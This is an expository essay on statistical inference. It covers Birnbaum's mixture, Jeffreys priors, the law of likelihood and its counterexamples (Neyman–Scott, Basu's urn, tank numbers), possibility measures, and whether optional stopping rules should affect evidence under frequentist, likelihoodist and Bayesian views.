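Birnbaum's mixture, in which a coin toss selects the plan, shows why a Jeffreys prior can't represent an opinion about θ. If we apply Jeffreys' rule after the coin toss, the toss changes our opinion about θ, even though the toss has nothing to do with θ. If we apply the rule to the whole mixture, we get a third prior, and the posterior probability that θ is at least 1/2 is 3.2% whichever plan the coin selects. A frequentist must similarly choose whether to average the p-value over the coin toss.

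Jeffreys's rule can also make the order of experiments matter. Normally, a Bayesian can use the posterior from one experiment as the prior for the next and get the same answer in either order. Suppose the two researchers' results come from separate runs, with six successes and eighteen failures in total. If we apply Jeffreys's rule to the first experiment to get a prior and then update on both results, we get Beta(6.5, 18.5) if the first experiment had a fixed number of trials and Beta(6, 18.5) if it had a fixed number of successes.

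The subjective Bayesians seem right about this, but an objective Bayesian can reply that a default prior is a convention rather than an opinion. That position is reasonable, but anyone who takes it gives up the Bayesian derivation of the likelihood principle, because the derivation requires the same prior for both experiments.

A convention for choosing priors doesn't have to depend on the experiment's design. Prosper recommends using a prior that the research community has agreed on and checking whether other reasonable priors give similar answers. For example, CDF and DØ, two particle physics collaborations, agreed to use a flat prior for cross-sections, which measure how readily particles interact. A prior chosen for the quantity itself, and not for each experiment, is compatible with the likelihood principle.

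### When the choice of design is evidence

Other people can sometimes learn something about θ from an experimenter's choice of design. Suppose a technician who knows the process well and is short of time chooses between the two plans. The technician is more likely to choose to wait for the third success if successes are common.

Suppose you think θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. You also think the technician will either wait for the third success or fix the number of trials at twelve, and that the probability of waiting is 80% if θ is 0.5 and 20% if θ is 0.1. The technician reports three successes in twelve trials. This result alone favours θ = 0.1 by about 1.6 to 1 under either plan. But the choice of plan is also evidence about θ. Given both the result and the plan, your probability that θ = 0.5 is 72% if the technician waited for the third success and 14% if the technician fixed the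 number of trials.

This doesn't refute the likelihood principle, because the choice of plan is part of your data. The full likelihood is the probability of choosing the plan given θ, times the probability of the result given the plan and θ. The two plans' full likelihoods are not proportional, so the principle doesn't imply that the evidence is the same in both cases. Berger and Wolpert apply the principle to two experiments only when the choice between them is uninformative, as with a coin toss.

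The technician, by contrast, learns nothing more about θ from their own choice of plan, because whatever they knew about the process is already in their prior. Their posterior is therefore the same under both plans.

Other features of an experiment can carry information that someone might forget to count as data. In an example from Berger and Wolpert, θ is either 0.49 or 0.51, and the experimenter stops at the first observation that arrives after one minute. Observations arrive about once a second if θ is 0.49, but only about once an hour if θ is 0.51. The successes and failures among sixty observations would hardly distinguish the two values, but the arrival of sixty observations in about a minute practically proves that θ is 0.49. The arrival times therefore belong in the data, and so in the likelihood.

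Jeffreys's rule is hard to defend in the same way, by treating the design as a clue to what the experimenter expected, because the same design can fit opposite expectations. A technician who is short of time might wait for the third success because successes seem common, while one who is afraid of finding none might do so because they seem rare. Jeffreys's rule shifts the prior towards small values of θ in both cases, and would do so even if a coin toss had selected the plan.

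## What can be inferred from the likelihood alone

Someone without a prior who accepts the likelihood principle knows that the two researchers with three successes in twelve trials have the same evidence, but needs a further rule to work out what that evidence shows. The usual choice is the law of likelihood. Likelihoodism is the view that statisticians should measure evidence by this law and leave out priors that have no empirical basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* names Edwards and the American statistician Richard Royall as prominent likelihoodists.

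### Likelihood ratios and likelihood intervals

Under the law of likelihood, the ratio L(θ₁)/L(θ₂) measures how strongly the data favour θ₁ over θ₂. For three successes in twelve trials, the ratio for θ = 1/4 against θ = 1/2 is 19683/4096, or about 4.8.

Royall gave such numbers a meaning by comparing them with draws from an urn. One urn contains only white balls, and another contains equal numbers of white and black balls. We draw balls from one urn, putting each one back. Every white ball doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the all-white urn, so three in a row give a ratio of 8 and five in a row give 32. Royall used 8 as the benchmark for strong evidence and 32 for very strong evidence. The ratio of 4.8 in the running example is slightly stronger evidence than two white balls in a row, so it is weak by this standard.

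A likelihood interval contains every θ whose relative likelihood is above some threshold. With a threshold of 1/8, the interval for three successes in twelve trials runs from 0.06 to 0.54. For any value outside it, the data favour some other value by more than 8 to 1. With a threshold of 1/32, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.62. Both intervals include θ = 1/2, and neither depends on which plan the researcher followed.

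The interval does not give a probability that θ lies inside it. The law of likelihood also cannot be used to assess a single hypothesis on its own. Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, reports that Royall thought it was futile to ask whether data are good evidence for a hypothesis without naming a rival. She objects, much as Fletcher did, that this rules out checking whether a single model is adequate.

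### Whether a ratio of 8 always means the same thing

Hacking's main example against his own law, in his 1972 review of Edwards's book, was about enemy tanks numbered from 1. We capture one tank at random, and its number is 2,176. If the enemy made N tanks, the probability of this was 1/N, as long as N is at least 2,176. The best-supported total is therefore 2,176, the smallest possible, and the data favour it over 3,000 by 1.4 to 1.

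Hacking considered an example with a likelihood ratio of 1.4. We could easily find a normally distributed measurement, and two values for its mean, with the same ratio, but he was not inclined to say that the evidence was equally strong in the two cases. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, agrees that the ratio doesn't measure evidence on a common scale, but thinks it can be calibrated.

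The coverage of likelihood intervals also varies between models. For a normal measurement with a known variance, the 1/8 interval extends 2.04 standard deviations on either side of the reading and has 96% coverage. For the tanks, the interval runs from the number on the captured tank to eight times that number. It misses the true total only if the captured tank was among the first eighth of those made, so its coverage is about 87.5%.

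The coverage of a 1/8 likelihood interval can be far worse. Martin discusses an urn that Basu invented, with 1,000 balls. Twenty are labelled with the unknown θ, and the other 980 with different known multiples of θ, all between 9.9θ and 10.1θ. We draw one ball, labelled x. The likelihood is 0.02 for θ = x and 0.001 for each of 980 values close to x/10. The data therefore favour θ = x over every other value by at least 20 to 1, and the 1/8 interval contains only x. But 98% of the balls have labels about ten times θ, so the interval's coverage is only 2%.

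Likelihoodists can answer that the ratio does have a constant meaning. As Royall pointed out, it is the factor by which the data change the odds between two hypotheses. A ratio of 1.4 moves someone from even odds to 1.4 to 1, whether the hypotheses are 2,176 and 3,000 tanks or Hacking's two means. This seems right when there are only two hypotheses, but an interval compares one value with many others. In Basu's urn, each of the 980 values near x/10 has one-twentieth the likelihood of x, but someone who thought all 981 candidates equally probable beforehand should be 98% sure that θ is near x/10.

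*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (Zamani, 2024) retells an example from Evans in which the data leave only two possible values for the unknown θ. θ is a word, and we see either θ itself or θ with one random letter added to the end. Suppose the alphabet has 9,999 letters, θ appears unaltered 1.01% of the time, and each possible extra letter has a probability of 0.0099%. If we see the word x, then θ is either x or x without its last letter, and the data favour x by 102 to 1. Yet for any θ shorter than the maximum length allowed, the shorter word is the true one 99% of the time.

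The likelihoodist answer still works here, but it needs a prior. If all lengths are equally probable beforehand, each word starts out 9,999 times as probable as each word one letter longer. This outweighs the likelihood ratio of 102 in favor of x, so the shorter word ends up 98 times as probable as x. Someone who has only the likelihoods and treats that ratio as a reason to believe x will nearly always be wrong.

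The two examples show that the best-supported hypothesis can be neither probably true nor close to the truth. They don't count against the likelihood principle. A rule of always choosing the shorter of the two words uses only the likelihood function, so it obeys the principle, and it is right 99% of the time.

### The hypothesis that whatever happened had to happen

Barnard found a more general problem when he reviewed Hacking's book in 1972. Hacking had proposed rejecting a hypothesis if some rival is much better supported. Barnard replied that there is always such a rival, namely "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

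In the running example, this is the hypothesis that the three successes and nine failures were bound to occur in exactly the order they did. It gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, compared with 1 in 852 for θ = 1/4 and 1 in 4,096 for θ = 1/2. By Royall's standard, the evidence against every constant θ is overwhelming.

Royall accepted this kind of result. He imagined shuffling an ordinary-looking deck of cards and turning over the ace of diamonds. The data favour "all 52 cards are aces of diamonds" over "this is a normal deck" by 52 to 1, and any other card would have favoured its own trick deck by the same ratio. Royall argued that we are reluctant to believe in the trick deck because we thought such decks very improbable to begin with, and the evidence, though strong, is not strong enough to overcome that.

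Another point in Royall's favour is that misleading evidence for a rival fixed in advance is rare. A normal deck produces a ratio of 52 in favour of the all-aces-of-diamonds deck with probability only 1/52. Drawing the ace of diamonds also isn't evidence that the deck is *some* kind of trick deck if all 52 kinds are equally probable, because a trick deck would then yield that card 1 time in 52, just like a normal one. Similarly, if the sequence of successes and failures was predetermined but could have been any of the 4,096 possible sequences with equal probability, the likelihood is 1/4,096, the same as for θ = 1/2.

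Mayo objects that prior beliefs can't do the job Royall gives them. She thinks a hypothesis found by searching through the data deserves less credit than the same hypothesis specified beforehand, because the search was bound to find something, but the prior is the same in both cases. Explanations found by searching can also be very convincing, so their priors may not be low when they need to be. This is a serious practical problem, but part of it arises because researchers who search often report only what they found. The likelihood has to allow for that selection, as it would for discarded voltmeter readings.

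Birnbaum's own version, from 1969, helped to turn him away from likelihood. An instrument that is either perfect or very imprecise takes one reading of an unknown whole number μ. An imprecise instrument makes an error of k, in either direction, with probability (100 − |k|)/10,000 for errors smaller than 100. Suppose the reading is 17. If μ is 17 and the instrument is perfect, the probability of this reading is 1. If the instrument is imprecise, the probability is at most 1%, whatever μ is. The likelihood therefore favors a perfect instrument with μ = 17 over an imprecise one with any value of μ by at least 100 to 1. The same is true of every other reading, so an imprecise instrument is certain to produce apparently strong evidence that it is perfect. Birnbaum concluded that likelihoods do not allow any "useful appraisal" of the probability of being misled.

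Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’ or ‘determinist’ hypothesis*, replies that Birnbaum's question was only about the instrument, but the likelihoods he compared also depend on μ. They strongly favour "μ is 17 and the instrument is perfect" over every other combination, but μ is a nuisance parameter, an unknown that affects the data but isn't of interest. Lew compares the problem to drawing one ball from an urn that contains either a single colour or 201 colours. If we don't know what the single colour would be, drawing one blue ball doesn't help us decide which kind of urn we have.

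Lew therefore uses only the number of different values in the sample. One reading always gives one value, so the likelihood ratio between the two instruments is 1. Averaging the likelihood over all values of μ with equal weights gives the same answer. With two readings the problem disappears. If they differ, the instrument can't be perfect. If they agree, this strongly suggests that it is, and an imprecise instrument would give two identical readings only 0.67% of the time. (Lew puts this below 0.01%, which is the highest probability of any particular matching pair, such as 17 and 17.)

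This seems a good answer to Birnbaum. Lew's answer to the predetermined sequence is weaker. Lew holds that the law compares only values within one statistical model, and that a coin with a constant θ and a predetermined sequence belong to different models. But we can write down a larger model in which each toss has its own probability of heads. Lew thinks no sensible person would choose that model, and that anyone who did would give the predetermined sequences a very low prior, but neither judgement follows from the likelihoods alone.

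A Bayesian who gives every μ equal prior weight obeys the likelihood principle and learns nothing about the instrument from one reading. So Birnbaum's example is an objection to taking one parameter's value from the best-fitting combination of parameters, not to the likelihood principle.

### Composite hypotheses and nuisance parameters

The law of likelihood compares hypotheses that each give the data a definite probability, but many hypotheses of interest don't do so. In one of Royall's examples, researchers hope that a new treatment works more often than the old one, which succeeds about 20% of the time. The new treatment works for 9 of 17 patients. A significance test rejects the hypothesis that its success probability θ is at most 0.2, with a p-value of 0.003.

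The hypothesis "θ is greater than 0.2" is composite, meaning it covers many values of θ, so its likelihood depends on how we weight them. With equal weights on all values from 0.2 to 1, the data favour it over θ = 0.2 by 33 to 1. If we put all the weight on values above 0.8, the range the researchers had hoped for, the data favour θ = 0.2 by 1.8 to 1. The weights act as a prior, so a strict likelihoodist can't choose them.

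Royall therefore denied that the data are strong evidence for "greater than 0.2" over "at most 0.2", since they favour θ = 0.2 over θ = 0.9 by 22 to 1. Mayo finds this an odd reading of the claim. When she infers that θ is greater than 0.2, she means that it exceeds 0.2 by some amount, not that every larger value fits the data better than 0.2 does. The researchers would surely mean the same. A likelihoodist can still report that the data favour θ = 0.53, the observed success rate, over θ = 0.2 by 91 to 1, but this doesn't directly answer the researchers' question.

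One way to avoid weights is to give each composite hypothesis the likelihood of its best-fitting member. This can give badly wrong answers if there are many nuisance parameters. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott gave the classic example in 1948. A laboratory measures each of n objects twice. The errors are normally distributed with the same unknown variance σ², and each object has its own unknown true value. We want to estimate σ².

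The maximum likelihood estimate of each object's true value is the average of its two readings. If the readings differ by D, each lies D/2 from that average. The estimate of the variance is the average squared distance, so each object contributes D²/4. But D is the difference between two independent errors, so D² is 2σ² on average. The estimate is therefore

average of D²/4 ≈ 2σ²/4 = σ²/2

For example, readings of 10 and 12 contribute 1 to the estimate, when they should contribute 2. Measuring more objects doesn't help, because each new object adds another unknown true value, and the estimate converges to half the correct value.

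The likelihood ratios are just as misleading. Suppose σ² is really 1 and the laboratory measures 100 objects. If we pair each variance with the true values that best fit the data, typical data favour σ² = 0.5 over σ² = 1 by about 240 million to one.

In *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue against maximum likelihood and the law of likelihood. They propose a penalty for parameter values under which the data would look unusual. With 100 objects, the sum of the squared distances divided by the true σ² should be about 100. Dividing by 0.5 gives about 200, which would be extremely improbable if σ² were 0.5. In their simulation, the estimate moved from about 0.5 towards 1 as they increased the penalty. But the penalty is based on a p-value, so it depends on outcomes that did not occur.

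A simpler solution is to use the likelihood of the differences D alone, since their distribution depends only on σ². This likelihood peaks at the average of D²/2, which converges on the true variance. A Bayesian who puts a flat prior on every object's true value gets the same likelihood for σ², and obeys the likelihood principle. So the Neyman–Scott problem is a strong objection to maximising over nuisance parameters, but not to the likelihood principle. It is a weaker objection to the law of likelihood, which correctly implies that the best-fitting combination of 101 parameters fits better than the true one, though we learn very little about the variance from this.

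Jiang and colleagues also discuss an example from the statistician Lucien Le Cam in which the likelihood has no maximum. Each observation is normal with mean μ and variance 1, except that with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ its variance is some unknown σ² instead. If we set μ equal to one of the observations and let σ² shrink towards zero, the likelihood grows without limit. This problem depends on treating observations as infinitely precise. If we record them to two decimal places, the component with variance σ² can add at most 10⁻⁵⁰ to the probability of any reading, so the likelihood no longer grows without limit.

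None of these examples refutes the likelihood principle itself, because none includes two outcomes with proportional likelihoods that clearly call for different conclusions about θ.

### Dividing the likelihood by its integral

Basu's proposal to rescale the likelihood into a probability distribution would solve several of these problems. Composite hypotheses would have probabilities, and we could sum over nuisance parameters. But the size of a hypothesis would then affect its probability. In Martin's example, a wide interval would be more probable than a narrow one inside it, even though the added values all fit the data worse.

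Basu worked with a finite list of values, but the difficulty remains because the probability of each hypothesis then depends on how many others are on the list. The economist G. L. S. Shackle compared this to praising a play's leading actors less because many extras had crossed the stage.

A wider interval is a weaker claim, so it is more probable, as a Bayesian will point out. But this assumes that the probability assigned to the extra values means something. If it comes only from the rescaling, it can be seriously misleading, as Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson showed in 2019 with their false confidence theorem. The theorem applies to any probability and any frequency below 1. With both set at 99%, for example, it implies that, whatever the true θ is, there is a false hypothesis to which the rescaled likelihood assigns a probability of more than 99% in more than 99% of data sets.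 The same holds for Bayesian posteriors and for any other method that turns data into a probability distribution over a continuous θ.

Such a hypothesis is easy to construct. Suppose θ is really 5, and consider the claim that θ is *not* between 4.99 and 5.01. The excluded interval is so narrow that, with one normal measurement of variance 1, the rescaled likelihood gives this false claim a probability of at least 99.2% whatever the reading.

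The theorem matters more when the false hypothesis is one that people care about, unlike the interval in that example, which no one was likely to ask about. Jiang and colleagues describe such a case, a problem from Charles Stein. We measure 100 quantities once each, with errors of variance 1, and want to know the sum of their squares. Suppose the true sum is 160. Each error adds 1 on average, so the squared readings total about 260. Rescaling the likelihood over all 100 quantities into a probability distribution adds another 100, so the distribution for the sum is centred near 360. In nearly every data set, it gives a probability above 99% to the false claim that the sum exceeds 200.

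Martin concludes that the likelihood alone can't reliably support probabilities for θ. He exempts priors that are a genuine part of the model. If θ was drawn at random from a known distribution, the posterior probabilities are right on average over that distribution. But a default prior doesn't help, because the problem also arises with default priors that aren't flat.

### Taking the maximum over a hypothesis

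Martin's starting point is to give a hypothesis A the highest relative likelihood of any value in it:

η(A) = the maximum of η(x,θ) over all θ in A

This is a possibility measure. Unlike a probability, it doesn't increase when we add parameter values that fit the data worse, so it is the same for Martin's two intervals. The calculation also needs no weights.

The best-fitting θ lies either in A or outside it, so at least one of the two always has a possibility of 1. A high value of η(A) therefore doesn't support A by itself. With three successes in twelve trials, "θ is between 0.2 and 0.3" has a possibility of 1, but its negation has 0.93, so the data hardly distinguish them. The data support A only when η(A) is high and the possibility of its negation is low. "θ is less than 1/2" has a possibility of 1 and its negation has 0.21, which is some support, though not enough by the 1/8 standard.

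We can thus use the measure to rule out a hypothesis if every value in it fits badly, and to support a hypothesis by ruling out its negation. However, the cases of the tanks and Basu's urn show that no single threshold for a bad fit is equally reliable in every model. Zamani adds that a maximised likelihood is generally not a likelihood, because it isn't the probability of the data under any one hypothesis, so it needs a separate justification.

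With many nuisance parameters, the relative likelihood can be unreliable even for ruling values out. In Stein's problem, typical data give the true sum of squares a possibility of only 0.002, so we would reject the true value. Martin therefore calibrates the relative likelihood using its sampling distribution. This restores reliability but violates the likelihood principle unless one makes further adjustments.

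### Evidence without belief or action

Royall distinguished three questions: how to interpret the data as evidence, what to believe, and what to do. The law of likelihood answers only the first. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze, 2022) gives the example of Eve, a patient who tests positive for a skin disease. The test detects 95% of cases and gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people, so the result favours disease by 19 to 1. But if only one person in 10,000 has the disease, the probability that Eve has it is about 0.2%. Whether to treat her also depends on how much harm the treatment would do if she were healthy.

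Here the prior comes from known frequencies, and likelihoodists are willing to use it. Scientific theories usually have no such frequencies. Gandenberger's *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (2016) argues that without them there is no good way to get from likelihoods to beliefs or actions, and that likelihoodism is therefore not a real alternative to Bayesian and frequentist methods.

Gandenberger rejects the rule that we should believe one hypothesis over another whenever their likelihood ratio exceeds some fixed number. Tokhadze explains why with the example of a machine that selects some of ten tickets. It may choose at random, or it may be built to select the same set every time. Suppose it selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. The data favour "it was bound to select exactly these" over "it chose at random" by 1,024 to 1, but we knew beforehand that some hypothesis of this kind would be favoured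 by that ratio. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because with enough tickets the ratio would exceed any threshold.

Tokhadze replies that the threshold can vary with the problem. Here we could set it above 1,024, so that one run would not convince us, but below 1,024², or about a million, so that two identical runs would. This gives sensible answers, but we need a reason to put the threshold there. The natural reason for setting it above 1,024 is that there are 1,024 possible sets, so each one was improbable to begin with, and this is a judgement about priors.

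Tokhadze's positive proposal relies on more than the likelihood. To decide which of two theories is more probable, we need only the ratio of their priors besides the likelihoods, and we can sometimes estimate this ratio from the theories' simplicity, scope and past success without giving either one a probability. For example, we might judge two explanations of brain scans roughly equally plausible beforehand, even though neither has a definite probability and there may be other explanations nobody has thought of. This is a reasonable account of how scientists compare theories, but Tokhadze grants that in some cases nobody can estimate the ratio objectively. Gandenberger (2014), in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, claims to prove that no rule based purely on likelihoods meets even minimal requirements for guiding our commitments to hypotheses.

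The philosopher Elliott Sober, a leading likelihoodist, doesn't try to meet this demand. He advises us to be Bayesians when the priors have empirical support, and otherwise to "change the subject" from what to believe to which hypothesis the evidence favors. On this view, measuring evidence is a separate task from deciding what to believe, so it is not a failure of likelihoodism that it doesn't tell us what to believe.

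A fair defence of reporting likelihoods is that any reader with a prior can use them to work out their own posterior, without having to accept anyone else's. But if a researcher publishes the likelihood function for three successes in twelve trials, readers who have no prior, and who turned to likelihoods for that reason, learn only that the data favour θ = 1/4 over θ = 1/2 by 4.8 to 1. To decide how to act on that, they must either find a prior or judge their method by how often it would lead to errors.

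## Whether the stopping rule should matter

How often a method leads to errors depends partly on the stopping rule, the researcher's rule for when to stop collecting data. If the decision to stop depends only on the data, the rule changes the likelihood function by at most a constant factor. Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle must therefore treat the rule as irrelevant to the evidence about θ, even if the researcher kept going until the result looked good. Statisticians call this the stopping rule principle. George Barnard proposed it in the 1940s, before the likelihood principle had a name, because he was reluctant to let an experimenter's intentions affect the conclusions.

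### Why the rule cancels

Shaw (2022), in *Statistical Inference Lecture Two*, describes a stopping rule as a list of probabilities. After seeing the first j observations, the researcher takes another with probability pⱼ, which can depend on those observations but not on θ. The probability of getting the data x₁, …, xₙ and then stopping is

L(θ) = f(x₁, …, xₙ; θ) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ₋₁ × (1 − pₙ)

Only the first factor involves θ. If two stopping rules could both have produced the same data, the likelihoods under the two rules differ only by a constant factor, so the data give the same evidence about θ under the likelihood principle.

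In the running example, given where the successes fell, the experiment was certain to continue through trial eleven and stop after trial twelve under either plan. All the stopping factors are therefore 1, and the full sequence has probability θ³(1−θ)⁹ under both plans. The numbers 220 and 55 appear only if we record the totals instead of the sequence.

The principle would make research much easier. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that many experimenters would like to collect data until they have proved their point, disproved it, or run out of "time, money, or patience". Berger and Wolpert add that when a trial gives overwhelming results sooner than expected, frequentists must either finish it, which may be wasteful or dangerous to patients, or stop and lose the error rates they had planned for. If an experimenter dies without recording the stopping rule, a frequentist has to guess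 it before analysing the data.

### When stopping is evidence in itself

The factors don't cancel if the decision to stop depends on θ in a way that the recorded data don't capture. Suppose a colleague at another hospital gives the same treatment to four patients and tells the researcher to stop if at most one of them recovers. The researcher will be told to stop 82% of the time if the recovery rate θ is 0.2, and 31% of the time if it is 0.5. Being told to stop therefore favours 0.2 over 0.5 by 2.6 to 1, whatever the researcher's own patients show. Statisticians call such a rule informative, and the stopping rule principle does not apply to it.

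The remedy is to count the four patients' results as data, just as researchers should count the extra information when observations arrive at a rate that depends on θ. Berger and Wolpert think informative stopping rules are rare once researchers record everything they observed. They also warn against calling a rule informative just because the number of observations provides information about θ. A long wait for the third success suggests that successes are rare, but the likelihood already includes the failures that made the wait long.

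*Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) notes that stopping can also depend on something other than θ, such as the budget. This is harmless if the budget is unrelated to θ. But if the sponsor paid for a large trial because of private evidence that the treatment works, the budget is itself evidence about θ. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher 2023) therefore requires θ to be independent of any unknowns that affect stopping.

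### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

The best-known objection to the stopping rule principle is that it seems to let a researcher reach a false conclusion on purpose. Suppose the observations are normally distributed with unknown mean θ and variance 1. After each observation, the researcher computes z, which is √n times the average of the n observations so far. If θ = 0 and the sample size is fixed, |z| exceeds 1.96 5% of the time. This researcher instead continues until |z| exceeds 1.96, then stops and reports the result.

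The researcher is certain to succeed, even if θ is exactly 0. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, |z| keeps returning to values near

√(2 log log n)

as n increases. This grows without limit, so |z| eventually passes 1.96 or any other threshold. It grows extremely slowly, though. With a threshold of 3, more than half of such researchers would still be waiting after a quadrillion observations.

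With a threshold of 1.96, the problem is much more practical. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out in 1969 to find how quickly repeated testing raises the error rate, for binomial, normal and exponential data. For normal data and equally spaced tests, the chance of at least one "significant" result when θ = 0 is:

| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
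| Chance that some \|z\| exceeds 1.96 | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% |

Frequentists can monitor a trial if they allow for the repeated tests in advance. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a significance threshold of 1.07% at each of ten tests keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

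Even a little flexibility about when to stop collecting data can produce more false positives. Fletcher cites simulations by Simmons and colleagues in which testing 20 people per group, then adding 10 more per group if the result wasn't significant, raised the false-positive rate by about half.

Deborah Mayo describes a researcher whose test statistic finally reaches 1.96 at observation 169. If the sample size had been fixed at 169, the p-value would be 5%. If the researcher tested after every observation, the chance of reaching 1.96 by then would be about 41% when θ = 0. Under the likelihood principle, the evidence against θ = 0 is the same in both cases. Cox wrote in 1977 that an example like this is "enough to refute the strong likelihood principle" (quoted in *Who is allowed to cheat*, 2014).

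### The limit on misleading likelihood ratios

Likelihoodists reply that researchers who keep collecting data until it supports a particular false hypothesis over the truth will usually fail. If H is true and K is a rival chosen beforehand, the chance that the data ever favour K over H by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k, however long the researcher continues.

To prove this, list every sequence of observations that brings the likelihood ratio to k or more for the first time. Each of these sequences is at least k times as probable under K as under H:

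P(sequence under H) ≤ P(sequence under K) / k

No sequence on the list is the beginning of another, so at most one of them can occur in any experiment. Their probabilities under K therefore add up to at most 1, and their probabilities under H add up to at most 1/k.

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which covers any non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and is never expected to rise, given its history. Under H, the likelihood ratio is such a quantity, because each new observation multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1. The inequality also underlies procedures whose error guarantees hold under every stopping rule.

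*On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) credits the bound to Herbert Robbins and quotes Royall's remark that an unscrupulous researcher who tries to beat it will probably be "eternally frustrated". If strong evidence requires a likelihood ratio of 8, Royall's benchmark, the researcher fails at least 87.5% of the time.

The risk is much lower with a fixed sample size. For normal data with variance 1, let a be √n times the distance between the two means. If H is true, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is aZ − a²/2, where Z is a standard normal variable. The ratio therefore reaches k only if Z is at least

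a/2 + (log k)/a

This threshold is smallest when a = √(2 log k), where it equals √(2 log k) too. For k = 8 that is 2.04, and Z exceeds it 2.1% of the time. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) gives the same worst case, and notes that it no longer applies if researchers check the data after every observation. The chance of misleading evidence can then come close to the 12.5% limit if the two means are close together. So the stopping rule can make strong misleading evidence about six times as common, even for a likelihoodist.

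A likelihood ratio of 8 isn't necessarily weaker evidence when the researcher kept collecting data until reaching it. In an example from Gandenberger's *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017), each patient recovers with probability 3/7 under one hypothesis and 6/7 under the other. Each recovery doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of 6/7, and each failure divides it by 4. A researcher who continues until the ratio reaches 8 will always get there if 6/7 is correct, and will get there with probability exactly 1/8 if 3/7 is correct.

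Suppose 1,600 researchers do this, and each hypothesis is correct for half of them. All 800 for whom 6/7 is correct will reach 8, as will 100 of the others. Among the 900 who succeed, 6/7 is correct 800 times, or 89% of the time. This is the same as the posterior probability for someone who starts with even odds and sees a ratio of 8. Being determined to reach 8 affects how many researchers get there, but it doesn't change how much we should trust their results when they do.

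### Where the limit doesn't apply

The bound assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the researcher compares a 0.6 chance of heads with a 0.4 chance. Each head multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each tail divides it by 1.5, so each toss is equally likely to raise or lower it, and it eventually reaches any level in either direction. The researcher can choose either false hypothesis and keep tossing until the ratio favors it by more than 8, which is certain to happen. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) describes a similar case, in which the hypotheses are "θ is below 1/2" and "θ is above 1/2" and the truth is exactly 1/2. There too, the ratio keeps swinging, so the researcher can wait until it favors the hypothesis they want.

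The researcher must also choose the rival before seeing the data. The proof fails if the rival is always the best-fitting value, because different sequences of data have different best-fitting values, and the sequences' probabilities under those values can add up to more than 1. For normal data, the relative likelihood of θ = 0 is exp(−z²/2). Even if θ = 0 is true, |z| eventually exceeds every threshold, so a researcher with enough time can make the relative likelihood of the true value as low as they like, and can wait until a 1/8 likelihood interval excludes it.

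Averaging over rivals avoids this if the weights are chosen in advance, because the average is then a single fixed rival and the 1/k bound applies to it. In Mayo's case, the best-fitting mean after 169 observations is 0.15, and the data favour it over θ = 0 by 6.8 to 1. But if we average the likelihood over all possible means, weighted by a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the data favour θ = 0 by 1.9 to 1, because most of the means in the average fit much worse than 0 does.

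To favour this average over θ = 0 by 8 to 1, the researcher would need a |z| of 3.06 after 169 observations and 3.66 after 10,000. The required value rises faster than √(2 log log n), so collecting more data doesn't guarantee reaching it. The Bayesian's protection in this case comes from the prior, not from the likelihood principle, so a likelihoodist who refuses to use weights doesn't have it.

### Flat priors and proper priors

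A flat prior over all real numbers gives no such protection. The posterior for θ is then a normal distribution centred on the observed average, and the usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96/√n. This interval excludes 0 exactly when |z| exceeds 1.96, so if θ = 0, the persistent researcher can always produce an interval that excludes the true value, as the British statistician Peter Armitage pointed out to Savage at a forum in 1959. The Bayesian's 95% interval therefore has zero coverage at θ = 0 under this stopping rule.

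Berger and Wolpert accept the calculation but deny that the Bayesian has been misled, because values near the average fit the data much better than 0 does. To keep 95% coverage, a frequentist would often have to report an interval that stretches to 0 and includes many values that fit badly. They also point out that a flat prior gives θ = 0 no special plausibility. Someone who thinks θ might well be exactly 0 should give that value a positive prior probability, and will then get a very different answer. In one of their examples, 10,000 observations have an average three standard errors from 0. Someone who gave θ = 0 a prior probability of 50%, and spread the rest over a normal distribution with variance 10, ends up 78% sure that θ = 0.

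This is a good reply for Bayesians who think carefully about their priors. It helps less for those who use a flat prior to avoid thinking about priors. In the post *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (2025), Mayo counts Armitage's result as an unwelcome consequence for Bayesians of ignoring the stopping rule.

A proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, guarantees that a Bayesian's intervals are right on average under any stopping rule that depends only on the data. Whenever the researcher stops, the 95% interval has a 95% posterior probability of containing θ. It therefore contains θ 95% of the time, averaged over all the values of θ that the prior allows and all the data they could produce. In the same sense, the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder wrote in 2014 that optional stopping "does not affect the interpretation of posterior odds" (quoted in *Sunday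 Bayes optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians*, 2016).

Intervals that are right on average can still fail for particular values of θ. With a normal prior centred on 0, a researcher who waits until the 95% interval excludes 0 will eventually succeed even if θ = 0. The intervals are right on average only because the prior gives θ = 0 probability zero. A simulation will therefore find a bias if it always sets θ to 0, but not if it draws θ from the prior, as a commenter suggested under the blog post *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* (2018).

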